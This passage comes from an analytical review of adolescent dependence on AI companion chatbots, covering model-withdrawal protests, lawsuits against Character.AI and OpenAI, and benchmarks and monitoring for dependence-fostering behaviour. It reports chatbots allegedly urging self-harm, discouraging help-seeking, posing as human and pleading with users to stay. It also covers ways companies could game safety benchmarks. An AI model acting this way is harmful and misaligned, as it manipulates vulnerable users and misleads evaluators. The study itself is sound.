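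Many separate accounts describe lost sleep, abandoned friends and repeated failed attempts to stop. It is unlikely that all of them were invented or written by adults, so they can still show that these problems occur, even though the accounts are self-selected. They also suggest causes that other researchers could test, for example by using a panel study to check whether new friendships precede a fall in use.

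### When a companion suddenly disappears

Companies sometimes remove a companion or change its personality for everyone at once. Users' reactions are informative because some come from people who had never tried to quit, though the best-documented cases mainly involved adults.

When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users experienced the change as their companion's death and as a betrayal by the company, according to a case study summarized in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Some said their companion had had a "lobotomy" (*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*). When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users grieved as if for a person, and others tried to recreate their companions on a different service.

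The protests over GPT-4o were much larger, although it was a general-purpose model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days. It withdrew the model again on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during the first withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user mourned a persona called Rui, who could not exist without that model.

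For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts under the hashtag from 6,270 accounts, up to March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model, and some gave two.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style or quality of its replies | 31% |
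| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

These figures are evidence against treating the whole protest as grief. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites attachment research as grounds for interpreting #keep4o as grief rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. Some users were clearly grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning, but it also quotes others who only compared the two models' performance. Lai found that posts complaining about a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to invoke users' rights, but not significantly more likely to express grief. People who post under a protest hashtag also have a reason to make their loss sound as serious as possible.

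### Grief or dependence

Grief is evidence of attachment, but not necessarily of dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites research in which active Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and second only to a pet. Few people would call someone dependent for crying over a pet's death. Some of the grief may also be for creative work, as a writer might cry over a lost manuscript. A teenager in the first Drexel study who cried when a favourite character went down had built a whole life story with him.

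When a company suddenly withdraws a companion chatbot, users' distress does not show whether they could have cut down by choice. Reactions to short interruptions are better evidence of dependence, because someone who panics when a site is down for a morning has not lost the companion for good and may be unable to manage without it for a few hours. One user in the second Drexel study built a replacement platform because they found waiting for access to return intolerable.

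The weeks after a permanent loss would also help to separate grief from dependence. Suppose two girls lose the same character. One cries for two days, then goes back to drawing and seeing her friends. The other stops sleeping, misses school and searches every night for a copy. Both grieve, but only the second shows signs of dependence. The protest studies recorded public posts but did not track how the people who wrote them coped afterwards.

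For adolescents, the distinction affects how to judge a sudden ban, such as Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for minors. If a teenager's distress is mainly grief, it may fade as it does after other losses, but if the chatbot was their only way of coping, the original problem remains.

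## Lawsuits and the documents they brought out

A Reddit post gives one person's account, which readers can seldom check. A lawsuit can add chat logs, diaries, medical records and sworn testimony. American courts can also order each side to hand over internal documents before trial, in a stage called discovery. These could show whether a company trained its chatbots to retain users and what it knew about the effects.

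The suits have so far revealed a lot about a few adolescents but very little about how the chatbots were trained. No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by October 25, 2026, according to Moen (2026), *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records on an app maker's website. The claims that families and states make about these companies are therefore still allegations.

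### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, about eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. The defendants were Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia (2024) brought claims including product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

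The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out the account of Sewell's mother in detail. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so the judge had to treat her factual allegations as true and ask whether they would support a legal claim. The order's statement that Sewell "became addicted to the app" summarizes her allegation and is not a finding.

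Garcia alleged that her son downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his room, and he quit his school's junior basketball team. He later paid for the premium version. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without one of the characters, that he felt he had fallen in love with it, and that they both became depressed when apart. His mental health and schoolwork declined. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it, wrote to the character again and died by suicide shortly afterwards.

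If true, this account describes emotional dependence and problematic use, not just heavy use, because he was distressed when away from the character and gave up a sport as his schoolwork suffered. The therapist who saw him at the time suspected something else, which shows how hard it is to prove the cause. If the therapist was wrong, the case also shows how easily a clinician can overlook a companion chatbot.

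Some of the chats in the order are relevant to emotional manipulation. In one, a character asked the boy to stay faithful to it and ignore other women's romantic interest. The farewell audit tested only replies to a goodbye, so it would not have covered this request.

Garcia also challenged the app's design, alleging that its characters imitated human hesitation with stutters and filler sounds, displayed an ellipsis as if they were typing, and often insisted that they were real people. She also alleged that the app lacked age verification and tools for reporting problems. Until August 2024, its listing rated it suitable for children aged 12 and over.

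She also alleged that even the characters users created depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. Audits could not settle this, and the order calls the influence of users' descriptions uncertain. The order's summary of the facts does not include a claim that the company rewarded its model for retaining users.

### The defences and the May 2025 order

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Its motion, quoted in the American Enterprise Institute commentary *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, cited cases in which courts had dismissed claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also said that liability would violate the rights of millions of users, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. All the defendants argued that the app was not a product under product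 liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

Character Technologies said publicly that it cared deeply about users' safety and wanted to provide a space that was engaging and safe, according to a report republished by the Free Speech Center.

Judge Anne Conway signed the order on May 20, 2025. The table combines the order with Moen's summary.

| Question | Ruling |
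|---|---|
| Can the company invoke its users' right to receive speech? | Yes |
| Are the chatbot's replies protected speech? | The judge was "not prepared" to say so at that stage |
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it |
| Can the claims against Google continue? | Yes, on the theory that it supplied a component and knowingly helped |
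| Can the founders be sued in Florida? | They could raise the objection again after discovery |
| Can the claim of intentionally inflicted emotional distress continue? | No |

Garcia agreed to drop Alphabet from the case. Her emotional distress claim failed because she had not properly alleged outrageous conduct by the defendants, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

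The ruling on products matters most for design. A missing age check is plainly a feature of the app, while a character's declaration of love looks more like expression. Training for engagement falls between the two because it is an engineering decision that shapes what the chatbot says. In discussing Google, the court accepted the model's human-like nature as an alleged defect. That suggests a court might treat a chatbot's general manner as design, but this court did not consider training for retention.

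The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court was plainly uncomfortable with the issue. If courts decide that chatbot replies are protected speech, families may find it much harder to sue over a character's pleas for a child to stay than over an app's failure to check the child's age.

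### The Texas and Colorado families

In December 2024 two parents sued the same defendants in Texas on behalf of a 17-year-old, J.F., and an 11-year-old, B.R. J.F.'s mother, A.F., told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that her son was a sociable boy with autism when he downloaded Character.AI in 2023 (A.F., 2025, *Testimony of A.F*). Within months, she said, he had daily panic attacks, withdrew from the family, lost 20 pounds and harmed himself. He was living in a residential treatment centre by the time of the hearing.

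A.F. said she found the conversations on his phone. She alleges that the chatbots encouraged self-harm, persuaded him not to seek help, exposed him to sexual content, and suggested that violence against his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The family already limited his screen time, used parental controls and did not allow social media. If these rules held, social media is a less likely explanation for his decline than it might be for another teenager's. A.F. also described the chats as deliberate manipulation by the people who programmed the chatbot. The logs could show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether its programmers intended to manipulate him.

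The families in the Texas case allege that Character.AI used children's conversations to improve its language model, and that this model was the basis for the $2.7 billion the company received from Google. The complaint's table of contents includes the claim that Character.AI did not pay for itself and "Was Never Intended to". If the families are right, the company could have wanted children to keep talking even if every conversation lost money. Character.AI's large losses fit this account, but they also fit a company that expected revenue to catch up with its computing costs.

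At the same hearing, Garcia (2025) said the chatbot's memory captured a "psychiatric profile" of children. Memory made little difference to attachment in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, but Sewell had used Character.AI for about ten months.

A.F.'s testimony also gives one reason so little evidence has become public. Character.AI argued that because her son had accepted its terms at 15, he was bound to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and the company's liability was capped at $100. A.F. said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration, and that it made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his clinicians' advice.

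In September 2025 Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in Colorado over the death by suicide of their daughter Juliana, who was 13. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) summarizes their allegations. Juliana grew closest to a character from a video game. Characters told her they loved her and had sexual conversations with her, and she withdrew from friends and family. In October 2023, the month before her death, she told one of the characters that she planned to end her life. Kentucky also cites a *60 Minutes* broadcast, which reported that she had expressed this intention 55 times and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help.

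The missing alert is a separate problem from dependence, and preventing one would not necessarily prevent the other. A chatbot could miss a crisis in a first-time user, and a user could be severely dependent without ever being suicidal.

### Settlement without a verdict

On January 7, 2026, the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. Google and Character.AI were also settling with families in Colorado, Texas and New York. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

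Moen reports that a California probate court approved a global settlement with "numerous claimants" in July, and a referee approved the individual agreements on October 11, the day before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Garcia dismissed her case on October 15 and the Texas case ended on October 21. The Colorado suit by Juliana's parents and a New York family's suit also ended that month. All four dismissals were "with prejudice", so the families cannot bring the same claims again. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the public docket.

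A settlement is weak evidence for either side. A company may pay to avoid a damaging trial even if it thinks it would win, and a family may accept because it cannot face years of appeals. The Garcia case also settled before trial, where witnesses could have explained under cross-examination how Character.AI trained its models.

### What Kentucky's complaint says about design and knowledge

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. According to WKMS (2026), Attorney General Russell Coleman said tens of thousands of Kentuckians, including thousands of minors, used the company's app. The state accuses the company of misleading families about safety and is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring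 changes.

The complaint combines company records with press reports, audits and the state's own inferences. These deserve different weight.

| What Kentucky alleges | What it cites | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing | Characters from children's shows, and new characters created to follow demand and trends | Inference from the visible product |
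| The design fuels attachment | Common Sense Media's audit | Outside test |
| Young people are "extremely addicted" | A news article from 2024 | Press report |
| The founders knew of the dangers before launch | Their earlier work at Google, interviews and a research paper | Public record, plus an inference about what they knew |
| The company heard about harmful chats after launch | Messages to its help centre in March and June 2025, and a reporter's email | Company correspondence |
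| The company used people's chats to refine its model without their consent | No document | Allegation without published support |

The last allegation is the closest the complaint comes to describing training. Training a model on conversations differs from rewarding it for making them longer. Chai did both, but Kentucky cites no document showing that Character.AI did.

The state also mentions reinforcement learning, but to argue that the company controls what its chatbots write and so cannot rely on Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. The company's control over training does not show what it trained the chatbots to do. Kentucky also cites the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who said on *60 Minutes* that sycophantic design exploits children's vulnerabilities to keep them engaged for as long as possible. His statement is an expert's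 interpretation, not an internal company record.

The evidence about the founders' knowledge is mixed. In January 2023 Shazeer said that Character.AI would be "super super helpful" to people who were lonely or depressed, which is good evidence that he expected vulnerable people to use it. In another interview he said that the company wanted to launch as fast as it could. The state infers that the founders disregarded known dangers, but someone who sincerely expected the product to help could have said the same things.

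Part of Kentucky's chronology is also wrong. Kentucky says in its complaint that the founders left Google despite the concerns raised by a controversy in June 2022, when a Google engineer publicly suggested that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, they had left in November 2021, so the controversy is not evidence of what they knew when they left. They could still have learned of it before Character.AI launched in September 2022, and Garcia alleges that Google had refused to release LaMDA on safety grounds while they worked there.

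### The unredacted version

The January complaint had many passages blacked out, but Kentucky filed an unredacted version on October 7, 2026. Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that the new version gives examples from 2025 in which chatbots insulted users and encouraged self-harm or extreme dieting. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children. In March 2025, a user complained to the help centre that a chatbot had turned hostile and urged them to end their life.

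That message is the clearest internal evidence to emerge because it shows that a warning reached the company. The January version says an automated reply promised to look into the report, but it does not establish whether anyone with authority over the model read the report.

The chats are harder to interpret. Horwitz describes their circumstances as unclear, so they could come from ordinary use or from people testing the app's limits. In October 2026 a journalist tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not. But Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, notes that the company had added safety measures since the alleged conversations, so the failed attempt is weak evidence of how the app behaved in 2025.

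These examples, such as a chatbot insulting a user's appearance, also differ from the flattery and pleas to stay that critics attribute to engagement training. If the chats are genuine, they are stronger evidence of inadequate safety filters than of an attempt to make users dependent.

In response to the original suit, Character.AI said that users' safety was its highest priority and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chat for American minors. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reports that the company was disappointed that Kentucky had sued after months of discussions. Google is not a defendant in Kentucky's case. A Google spokesman told Reuters that the company had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

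Other states may hold more evidence. Several began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued and identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty attorneys general have joined a filing in the bankruptcy case. The filing mainly concerns the private conversations the company holds and the protections a buyer should keep, not how the company trained its chatbots.

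### The suits against OpenAI

Plaintiffs in several suits allege that ChatGPT acted like a harmful confidant. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for his death, according to Nolan, who described the case as ongoing in January 2026.

Florida sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their state courts, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), which reports that at least eight states are suing the company.

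The states allege that ChatGPT feigns agreeableness and compassion while it preys on teenagers and other vulnerable people. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Dependence is only one part of the suits, which also concern medical advice, violence and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

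OpenAI admitted that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too agreeable, which supports one claim in the suits. The admission does not show that the company used agreeableness to prey on teenagers, which is a separate claim. A court could find that the company was careless without finding that it meant to make anyone dependent.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them. The Associated Press notes that all the allegations may predate the teenage version of ChatGPT released in August. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer.

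The table gives the latest known position in each case as of late October 2026.

| Case | Position |
|---|---|
| Garcia (Florida) | Settled and dismissed on October 15 |
| A.F. and A.R. (Texas) | Settled and dismissed on October 21 |
| Montoya and Peralta (Colorado) | Settled and dismissed in October |
| Kentucky against Character Technologies | Unredacted complaint filed on October 7; no finding of liability |
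| Raine against OpenAI | No finding of liability |
| Florida against OpenAI | No ruling |
| Other states against OpenAI | No ruling |

State lawsuits can lead to product changes without a verdict. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and promised stronger protections on Facebook and Instagram. A similar agreement with OpenAI might protect teenagers without establishing whether ChatGPT had made any of them dependent.

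### What a few severe cases can establish

The number of lawsuits is almost useless for estimating how common dependence is, because lawyers take cases in which the harm is grave and the records are good. A teenager who loses an hour's sleep every night will probably never appear in court, and neither will one whose parents never found the chats. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million American Character.AI accounts belong to minors. If one in 10,000 of those accounts belonged to a severely dependent adolescent, that would be 210 adolescents. A handful of lawsuits would be consistent with that rate, but also with one ten times higher or lower.

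The suits are not fully independent of one another. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented both Garcia and the Texas families, and the two complaints share some wording. Kentucky's accounts of the two deaths come largely from the families' filings, so they do little to corroborate those filings.

The chat logs are the most valuable part of this evidence. They can show when a boy first told a chatbot he loved it, how it answered and how often he came back the next day, while a survey might record only that he felt attached to it. But the passages in a complaint are chosen to support one side. Twelve disturbing exchanges from a log of 50 would mean something different from 12 in a log of 6,000, where hundreds of others might show the character urging the boy to sleep or talk to his parents. Even one reply can do serious harm, but judging what kind of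 relationship developed requires the whole log.

Causation is the most contested question. In Garcia's account, her son declined after he began using the app, which fits the claim that the app harmed him. However, he was at an age when mental disorders often begin, and the panel studies suggest that distress can come before dependence. Parents who look back after a death may also see a clearer turning point than they saw at the time. Dated records such as school grades, medical notes and subscription payments are less affected by hindsight.

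A jury could find for a family because the company failed to check ages or respond to a crisis, without deciding whether it had trained the chatbot to retain users. The best inside evidence of such training still comes from papers that Chai and Meta chose to publish and from journalists' interviews with OpenAI employees.

Complete chat logs could be useful even if no case reaches trial. If families were willing and their settlements allowed it, researchers could count how often a character asked a child to stay, claimed to be hurt or demanded loyalty, and check whether the child's use rose over the following days. A rise would give researchers a specific pattern to look for in other users, though it would not prove that the character caused the increase.

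## How dependence-fostering behaviour can be detected

Lawsuits usually reveal harmful chats only after someone has been hurt. Companies and outside researchers can look for the same behaviour earlier by testing a chatbot before release and monitoring its use afterwards. Most tests before release are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or scenarios with a rule for scoring the replies, so researchers can use it to compare models.

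### Benchmarks that score replies

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a benchmark specifically for companionship. They read 53 detailed Reddit posts about bonds with AI companions and listed what the users did, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They then used language models to write 368 prompts in which a user does these things. In one prompt, the user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them.

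Another model rates each reply as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four of these reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, claims to human qualities, attempts to prolong the conversation, and suggestions that AI is better than people. The other four maintain boundaries, for instance by pointing the user to other people or declining to act human.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulation, including "user retention". That name is misleading, because the category covers attempts to befriend the user, especially by posing as human, rather than to stop the user leaving.

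HumaneBench, a benchmark from the company Building Humane Technology, covers eight principles, including respect for users' attention and support for healthy relationships. Its developers ran each model with no special instructions, then with instructions to follow the principles, and then with instructions to disregard them (Rumage, 2025, *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*). Three AI models judged the replies, with some manual scoring (Bellan, 2025, *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*).

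| Benchmark | Test | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTIMA | 368 prompts, four models | One AI model, Qwen-3 | All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries |
| DarkBench, user retention | Part of a set of 660 prompts, 14 models | Three AI models, with human checks | The behaviour appeared in 77% of replies on average, from 41% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 97% (Llama 3 70B) |
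| HumaneBench | 800 scenarios, 15 models | Three AI models, plus manual scoring | Ten models became harmful when told to disregard the principles |

The DarkBench figures do not measure how often models behave this way in everyday use, because the prompts are designed to provoke the behaviour. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table.

Kaffee and colleagues conclude that chatbots set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable, but their results support this for only some models. When users disclosed grief, loneliness or mental health problems, Claude Sonnet 4 set boundaries as rarely as Google's Gemma 3, the model that reinforced companionship most overall. OpenAI's o3-mini set them more often.

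HumaneBench's third condition, in which models are told to disregard its principles, is the most relevant to companion apps because a companion's persona is also a set of instructions. By default, all 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria, although the news site ForkLog reports that they nudged users to keep chatting. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably under the third condition. In that condition, when asked whether it had feelings, Gemini 3 asked if it was the one "getting too attached". A model that passes by default may therefore fail once an app developer gives it the persona of a possessive girlfriend.

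INTIMA, DarkBench and HumaneBench all tested general-purpose models. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) points out that no existing benchmark tested companion apps and general-purpose models under the same conditions. Results from these three benchmarks therefore cannot show whether Replika, for example, encourages attachment more than ChatGPT does.

### Dark patterns in the rest of the app

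Buttons, rewards and notifications can also pressure users to stay, but a benchmark of a chatbot's replies does not cover them. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) provides a checklist for the whole product. The researchers, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed earlier lists of manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, in websites, games and other technology, and identified 37 that could apply to chatbots.

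| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | An app makes it hard to delete an account |
| Informationally misleading design | A chatbot claims to be a therapist |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days |
| False social and emotional connection | A companion on an app called Cute AI pleads with the user not to "leave cruelly" |
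| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Replika sends a blurred "romantic selfie" that the user cannot view without paying |

One example is a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests a break after a long session. The button to keep chatting is large and black, while the option to stop is small, plain text that reads "This was helpful". Testing only the chatbot's replies would miss this design.

The list shows testers what to look for, but not how common each pattern is or how much harm it does. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence, for instance, that companies target users at vulnerable moments. They also count a chatbot's personal backstory as "playacting", although many people open a companion app for that. They object mainly to making such behaviour the default, and recommend making it opt-in.

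### Testing whole conversations

A judge who reads a chatbot's replies one at a time can miss a harmful relationship because each reply can look harmless. "I'm always here for you" may comfort a girl after a bad day, but if the chatbot writes it every night for six weeks while she stops answering her friends, it may be helping to replace them. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that safety depends on how the relationship develops and whether the user can leave it, as well as on harmful content.

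*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's measures at several points in a conversation, as a simulated person reveals things about themselves. But it gives its three AI judges only one message and one reply at a time. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations.

One study tested ten models from 2026 in simulated conversations. An AI model played the user, with a persona, a goal and planned moves at certain points, such as objecting when the chatbot declined to take sides. After up to six exchanges, another model classified whether a particular behaviour had occurred. Each situation had one version with a teenager aged 13 to 17 and one with an adult.

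Longer test conversations can reveal dependence-fostering behaviour that shorter ones would miss. In one conversation, a simulated user felt unheard by their sister. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also adapted older benchmarks to this format, including HumaneBench and KORA, which covers risks to children.

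| Criteria | Helpful behaviour present | Harmful behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 62.8% | 35.0% |
| HumaneBench (adapted) | 64.4% | 34.0% |
| KORA (adapted) | 73.0% | 55.6% |

The models avoided pet names and terms of endearment in 13.3% of the relevant conversations, and avoided inviting further engagement in only 1.7%. The second criterion may be too broad, since every model failed it almost every time. It might count "let me know how it goes" as a failure, along with real pressure to stay.

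Overall, the models did better with teenagers than with adults. But with teenagers they were 20 percentage points less likely to give emotional support without signs of fostering dependence, such as claims of affection. Each criterion rests on only 30 conversations with teenagers (three situations for each of ten models), so this gap amounts to six conversations and needs a larger test. *SAFE-Teen* usefully runs each conversation with and without an instruction to take account of a teenage user.

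### How far to trust simulated users

Six exchanges are far fewer than a teenager might have with a companion over six weeks. Testers could load a chatbot's memory with an invented history of daily conversations, but they would not know whether a real teenager would have kept chatting long enough to create it.

The simulated users are also unusually persistent. Experts rated 81% of a sample of ImpactBench conversations as realistic, but said that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 71%. A lonely boy may never press his companion to say it understands him better than his sister does. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cautions that the scores don't measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or how it affects people.

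Training the simulator on real conversations could help. *ChatBench*, which covered subjects such as mathematics and physics, found that a model's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate people were when working with it. A simulator trained on real conversations between people and AI gave better predictions. A similar simulator of young companion users would need to be trained on their private chats.

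The AI judge is another source of error. GPT-5.6 Luna scored every ImpactBench conversation, although it was also one of the models tested and ranked second overall. Outside experts reviewed a sample, and their majority view matched its verdict in 83% of cases. But the experts often disagreed with one another about what counts as harmful, and a better AI judge would not settle those disagreements. On four HumaneBench criteria, their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

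### Gaming the score and penalizing warmth

Kran and colleagues suggest training models on DarkBench to remove dark patterns. This might work, or it might only teach a model to handle prompts like the 660 in the benchmark. A company could also train its chatbot to mention that it is an AI while it continues to encourage attachment. Gemini 3.7 Flash did both in the conversation about the sister, where it said that it lacked human empathy but still presented itself as better than talking to a person.

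A company could also raise its score without changing the model, by submitting a well-behaved model for testing and then selling it with a clingy persona, or by moving the pressure from the chat to notifications. Harm that affects only some users is also easy to miss, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, where a chatbot exploited a vulnerable 2% of users. Testers can make the tests harder to game by keeping some scenarios secret, changing them regularly and testing the finished app through ordinary accounts.

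A benchmark can also penalize kind replies. INTIMA treats follow-up questions as a possible way of retaining the user. Suppose a boy writes that his grandfather has died. Asking "What was he like?" prolongs the conversation, but a good friend might also ask it. A chatbot that gave him only the number of a grief counsellor would score better on boundaries but might leave him feeling dismissed. Feeling heard is part of how companions relieve loneliness in the short term. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) makes a similar criticism of child-safety benchmarks, which widely treat refusal as the main safeguard even though a reply can avoid all prohibited content and still be dismissive or unhelpful.

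Scoring support and harm separately reduces this problem. In ImpactBench, more helpful models also tended to be better at avoiding harm (a rank correlation of 0.94). This suggests that a company does not have to sacrifice helpfulness to avoid harm, although the correlation covers areas ranging from legal advice to privacy, not warmth specifically.

### Monitoring after release

A chatbot's maker can look for signs of dependence in users' real conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported a measure of emotional reliance, its term for exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of possibly heightened attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the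 time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. The company promised to include emotional reliance in its safety tests for future models. OpenAI wrote the standards and graded the results itself, so outsiders have reason to run their own tests.

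The 0.15% figure is not a rate of dependence, because it might include a user who writes one very affectionate message and miss a dependent user who spends every night in a fantasy story but never mentions how they feel. It is also for users of a general-purpose chatbot, and the rate on a companion app could be much higher.

Even an accurate classifier (a program that sorts users or messages into categories) would be unreliable for identifying individuals when dependence is rare. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 0.15% (1,500) are dependent, and the classifier flags 90% of dependent users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the others (its specificity). It would flag 1,350 dependent users and 9,985 others, so only about 12% of flagged users would be dependent.

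| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users are dependent, so about 12% of the classifier's flags are correct. Counting flags would also put the share of dependent users at 1.1%, more than seven times the true share.

The company's response to a flag should depend on this error rate. Showing a flagged user a summary of their hours does little harm if the flag is wrong, but an alert to parents would be mistaken almost nine times out of ten. A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct flags to about 92% if its errors were unrelated to the first check's. A short questionnaire would probably meet that condition better than another program reading the same chats.

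Some of the signs of dependence that *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) lists also leave traces in usage data, such as sessions at three in the morning on school nights, or an account that a user repeatedly deletes and restores. A goodbye followed by another hour of chat might be a failed attempt to leave.

Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation. The user might be on holiday, share a device with a sister or have thought of something else to say. Several signs together, and a clear change from the user's own habits, would be stronger evidence. The company still cannot tell whether a teenager who logs off at midnight goes to sleep or opens a rival app.

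Companies can also monitor the chatbot instead of the user. *AI Watchdog* (2026) uses a language model to detect manipulative patterns in messages. This method doesn't require guessing about anyone's mental health, and a company could use it to count how often each version of its chatbot pleads with people to stay.

### Comparing versions on wellbeing as well as retention

Companies that make companion chatbots are already equipped to run the most informative test, which is to randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and ask about effects such as changes in sleep. Chai and Meta have randomly assigned users in this way, but compared only how much people used each version.

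To test whether engagement tuning fosters dependence, a company could make two otherwise identical versions of a chatbot, one tuned for engagement and one not. It would assign users to them at random and follow them for several weeks or longer, measuring retention, wellbeing, sleep, time spent with other people and difficulty cutting down. It would also keep a small group on the untuned version for a year or more, with safety fixes but no later engagement tuning. Comparing that group with other users would show the combined effect of many updates that each looked harmless in a short test.

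Suppose that tuning a chatbot raises its 30-day retention from 15% to 18%. If users feel better and their sleep and social lives are unchanged, the tuned chatbot is probably just a better product. If they sleep less, see their friends less and more often fail when they try to cut down on using the chatbot, the company is retaining more users in a way that harms them.

The company would have to survey everyone it assigned to either version, including people who had stopped using the app. Surveying only the remaining users could mislead, because the tuned version might retain unhappy users who would have left the other one, so the two groups would contain different kinds of people.

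The company's great advantage is its number of users, because small effects take large trials to detect. A trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Severe harm to 2% of users might lower the average by only 0.02 standard deviations, which would take about 40,000 people per group to detect. Counting severe cases directly would take far fewer people, about 2,300 per group to detect a rise in severe problems from 1% to 2% of users.

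A company that already gives everyone a chatbot tuned for engagement could test whether the tuning fosters dependence in adolescents by moving a random group of them to an untuned version. This test would not expose anyone to additional engagement tuning. But a company may prefer not to know the result, since an unfavourable one could become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Access for outside researchers

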